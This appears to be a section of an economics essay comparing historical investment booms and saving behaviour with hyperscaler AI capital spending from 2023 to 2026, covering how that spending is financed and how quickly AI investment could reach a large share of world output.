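| Case | Peak share of GDP | How long it lasted | Who paid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China since the 1980s | about 47% (2011) | around 40% or more for two decades | households, companies, state banks | about 10% a year until 2010, about 5% recently |
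| Singapore | 47% (1984) | above a third for roughly two decades | compulsory pension saving, the state, foreign companies | 8–9% a year, 1966–1990 |
| Soviet Union after 1950 | about 30% (1980s) | rose for three decades | the state, by holding down consumption | 5–6% a year in the 1950s, about 2% by the early 1980s |
| British railways | about 7% (1847) | about five years | private shareholders | around 2% a year |
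| United States in the Second World War | about 37% (1944) | about four years | taxes, war bonds, bank lending | 17–19% a year, 1941–1943 |

The British figure counts only railway construction. The American figure is military spending, most of which went to weapons and soldiers' pay instead of productive capital.

Government compulsion explains much of this. In the 1930s the Soviet state took grain from collectivised farms and roughly doubled investment's share of output, while millions starved. The US government stopped production of civilian cars in 1942 and decided which factories got steel. American households saved about a quarter of their disposable income during the war, partly because there was so little to buy. By 1947, when goods were back in the shops, they saved well under 10%.

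Singapore and China financed their investment booms through a mixture of compulsion and choice. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1995) traced Singapore's investment from about 10% of GDP in 1960 to its peak in 1984. That year, employers and workers together had to pay 50% of wages into the national pension fund. Chinese households saved heavily by choice, but the state capped the interest on their deposits, and state banks lent the money to companies and local governments at low interest rates. Both countries also had plenty to invest in because they could import machines and methods that already worked elsewhere. The world as a whole can't import proven methods from elsewhere, and the return on AI capital has to come from machines doing people's work.

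Of past investment booms, Britain's railway boom comes closest to a society freely choosing to invest in a new technology. Shareholders paid for the lines in instalments, and the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850. By then railway shares had lost around two thirds of their 1845 value, and construction dropped sharply. Private investors will evidently put a large share of national income into one technology voluntarily, but perhaps not for long if the profits disappoint.

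In the first section's example, China's investment rate of 40% would be enough for explosive growth if A were 1.4, even with fast depreciation. If A were 0.7, an economy would need to invest at least 50% of its output, a rate no large economy has sustained in peacetime.

China, Singapore and the Soviet Union never came near 30% annual growth, because their machines still needed workers. China used to invest about 4% of GDP for each percentage point of growth and now invests about 8%. Young found that almost all of Singapore's growth between 1966 and 1990 came from adding capital and labour, with productivity growing only 0.2% a year. The Soviet Union doubled the share of GDP it invested after 1950, but its growth slowed. If machines could replace workers, the same investment might produce far more growth, so these cases are better evidence of how much societies will invest than of what AI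 investment would produce.

Wartime America moved more than a third of its output to new uses in about three years, which is also relevant to Benjamin Jones's doubt that an economy could install new equipment fast enough. But the country started with about 15% of its workforce unemployed, and its growth peaked at 19%.

### Does fast growth reduce saving?

Fast-growing countries usually save a lot, whereas we would expect them to save little if people consumed more in expectation of future wealth. *When Does Domestic Saving Matter for Economic Growth?* (Aghion, Comin and colleagues, 2009) compares East Asia with Latin America, which had similar incomes in the 1960s. Between 1960 and 2000, private saving averaged 25% in the East Asian countries and 14% in the slower-growing Latin American ones.

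Carroll, Overland and Weil (2000) argued that increases in growth tend to come before increases in saving, so this correlation may not simply mean that saving causes growth. They explained the order by habit. People judge their standard of living against what they are used to, so when their income jumps, their consumption catches up slowly and they save the difference.

A simple rule of thumb (not their model) illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose people aim to consume 80% of this year's income, but their consumption moves only 30% of the way from last year's level to that target. They end up saving about 24% of their income if it grows by 2% a year, 32% if it grows by 8%, and 48% if it grows by 30%. With habits like these, the extra saving that comes with explosive growth would help to finance the investment it requires.

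Aghion and colleagues dispute the habit explanation. They calibrated a version of the Carroll model and found that growth leads saving only in the very short run, so the model can't explain the pattern over a decade or more. In their own theory, saving lets local entrepreneurs invest in joint projects with foreign investors, who bring advanced technology. Their regressions show that higher saving predicts faster productivity growth in poor countries but not in rich ones, which fits this theory. If they are right, East Asia's experience is less informative about a world economy that has no foreign technology to import.

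The consumption rule from the second section fits East Asia poorly. With η at 2 and ρ at 2%, it implies that people who expect their consumption to grow by 8% a year need an 18% return before they save anything extra. Chinese bank deposits in the 2000s often paid less than inflation, yet households kept saving. Weak public pensions and difficulty borrowing gave them other reasons to save, but the rule would have badly underpredicted their saving.

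The same theory also implies absurdly high returns on capital. In *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, King and Rebelo (1989) asked whether rebuilding capital could explain Japan's postwar growth, which raised output per person from 19% of the US level in 1950 to 74% in 1980. In the standard model, where capital accounts for about a third of production, an economy producing 19% as much per worker as the US with the same technology must have less than 1% as much capital per worker. Each unit of capital then yields about 28 times as much as in the US. King and Rebelo calculated that Japan's return on capital in 1950 would have been around 500% a year.

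If new capital is costly to install, as in GATE, interest rates could stay moderate, but the price of machines already in place would have to swing far more than it actually did. King and Rebelo concluded that most growth must come from sources other than capital accumulation, such as better technology and skills.

Neither Japan nor any other fast-growing country has shown how people save at a 500% return, so nobody knows how they would respond to the 62% return in the earlier example. The return on AI capital also comes from a model, and if the actual return is much lower, the consumption rule predicts less saving and less growth. The evidence on habits makes a collapse in saving look less likely, but the Japanese example is a reason to distrust the very high returns that are supposed to prevent one.

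### AI spending since 2023

Most AI investment comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest cloud data centres. The next table gives capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The 2023 figure is from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own plans.

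| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP | Share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154bn | 0.6% | 0.15% | 43% |
| 2024 | $251bn | 0.9% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 2025 | $416bn | 1.4% | 0.35% | 72% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740bn | 2.3% | 0.6% | about 100% |

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before it invests anything. The last entry assumes this cash flow grows 23% in 2026, the recent trend Epoch AI found for these four companies and Oracle.

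In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon alone spent $79 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. Amazon's includes nearly $40 billion spent on warehouses and trucks in 2025, but the table omits Oracle and many smaller buyers. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power from the hyperscalers, so adding their computing bills would count the same chips twice. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts all AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 0.8% of GWP, whereas GATE's planner would invest 24%.

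The American share also depends on what one counts. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment and got about 0.8% of US GDP for the first quarter of 2026. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, counted the companies' total spending and expects about 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029. That share would be more than twice what telecom reached at its peak in 2000, but less than half of the 6.6% that went into housing in 2005. Investment in Britain's railways reached a similar share to housing, although the population was much poorer.

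Spending on robots is far smaller. The International Federation of Robotics has valued a year's installations of industrial robots at about $17 billion, roughly a fifteenth of what the four hyperscalers spent in 2024. Fitting a robot into a production line can cost a few times as much as the robot, but the total is still small by comparison even with that included. Investors are funding machines that could do office work, but so far very few that could build houses or more chip factories.

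### Who pays for the data centres?

The feedback loop depends on people reinvesting what AI produces, but most of the money now spent on AI comes from other sources. The four companies' operating cash flow rose from about $360 billion in 2023 to $580 billion in 2025. Even if AI had produced all of that increase, the increase would have covered only about half of their 2025 capital expenditure. AI's contribution must have been much smaller, because advertising, online retail and ordinary cloud services grew too.

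Those older businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover capital expenditure at all four companies. The companies' combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Oracle is in a weaker position, as The Next Web (2026) reported that Oracle's capital expenditure reached 174% of operating cash flow in its last financial year.

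Outside investors are making up the difference. FactSet (2026) calculated that new debt rose from 9% of the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. In June, Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sold new shares in an $85 billion programme, about half of it for purposes such as AI investment.

Much of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Developers often borrow to build data centres that a hyperscaler promises to rent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest debt that these promises support, so ordinary savers are already helping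 to pay for AI.

Some AI revenue is investors' money. A chipmaker or cloud company may invest in an AI lab, which spends the money on that company's chips or computing power. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is.

AI spending therefore mainly reflects the returns that companies and their lenders expect. It is good evidence that they will invest heavily before AI has paid for itself, contrary to what the argument that people expecting riches will consume early might suggest. But we can infer little from it about what share of AI's output people will reinvest once that output is large. AI profits covering the cost of new data centres would be better evidence. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), a bond investor's forecast, projects that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will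 fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

### The limits that appeared in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 shareholders were less willing to accept rising spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day at the end of October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) says the fall partly reflected worry that growth in search revenue had slowed to 12% and that AI may be taking users from search, which helps to pay for AI. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% late the same day, though Microsoft's had risen the day before after strong results.

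A wider sell-off followed in November, which Reuters linked to investors' worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

Lenders have become choosier but have not stopped lending. Brill notes that they increasingly want completed projects, faster repayment and more collateral, but the extra return they demand on highly rated corporate bonds has stayed below one percentage point. The hyperscalers have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion, so most of them could borrow much more.

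Physical delays are also holding back spending, and willingness to save doesn't remove them. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity, even though its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. FactSet describes a shortage of the memory chips that AI processors need, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency pointed to delays in connecting data centres to the grid.

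Governments influence the pace of AI investment but don't control it. Since 2025, US tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, and most American states exempt data centres from some sales taxes. But Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting them around Dublin. No government is directing output towards AI as the US government directed it towards the Second World War. A government that saw AI as decisive for national security might try, and the 1940s suggest it could raise investment very quickly.

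### How long until AI takes a tenth of world output?

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that five companies' capital expenditure is growing by 70% a year. If all AI investment kept growing at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, and nominal gross world product (GWP) grew by 5.5% a year, AI investment would reach 10% of GWP after a little over five years and 20% after nearly seven. If AI investment grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach those shares after about 12 and 15 years.

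The 70% pace would be very hard to finance. When AI spending reached 10% of GWP, it would exceed $16 trillion a year. The four companies' operating cash flow would be a little over $2 trillion if it kept growing at its recent 23% rate. Nearly all the rest would have to come from profits from AI or from other people's savings, and 10% of GWP is more than a third of what the world now saves.

Financial analysts expect hyperscaler spending to grow only slightly after 2027, from $1.1 trillion that year to $1.2 trillion in 2030, according to the consensus that Vanguard reports. Its share of GWP would fall slightly over that period. But analysts have been too cautious so far. FactSet notes that they have repeatedly raised their estimates and moved the expected year of fastest growth later.

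Memory prices also rose sharply, so part of the recent growth in spending bought less equipment than it seems to. About 60% of the hyperscalers' data centre spending now goes on computing equipment, up from 43% in 2022. If chips last five years and spending on them stays flat, then after five years all of that spending goes on replacing retired chips. Computing power would still grow as chips improved, but investors would have to spend more each year to keep increasing the total value of the chips in use.
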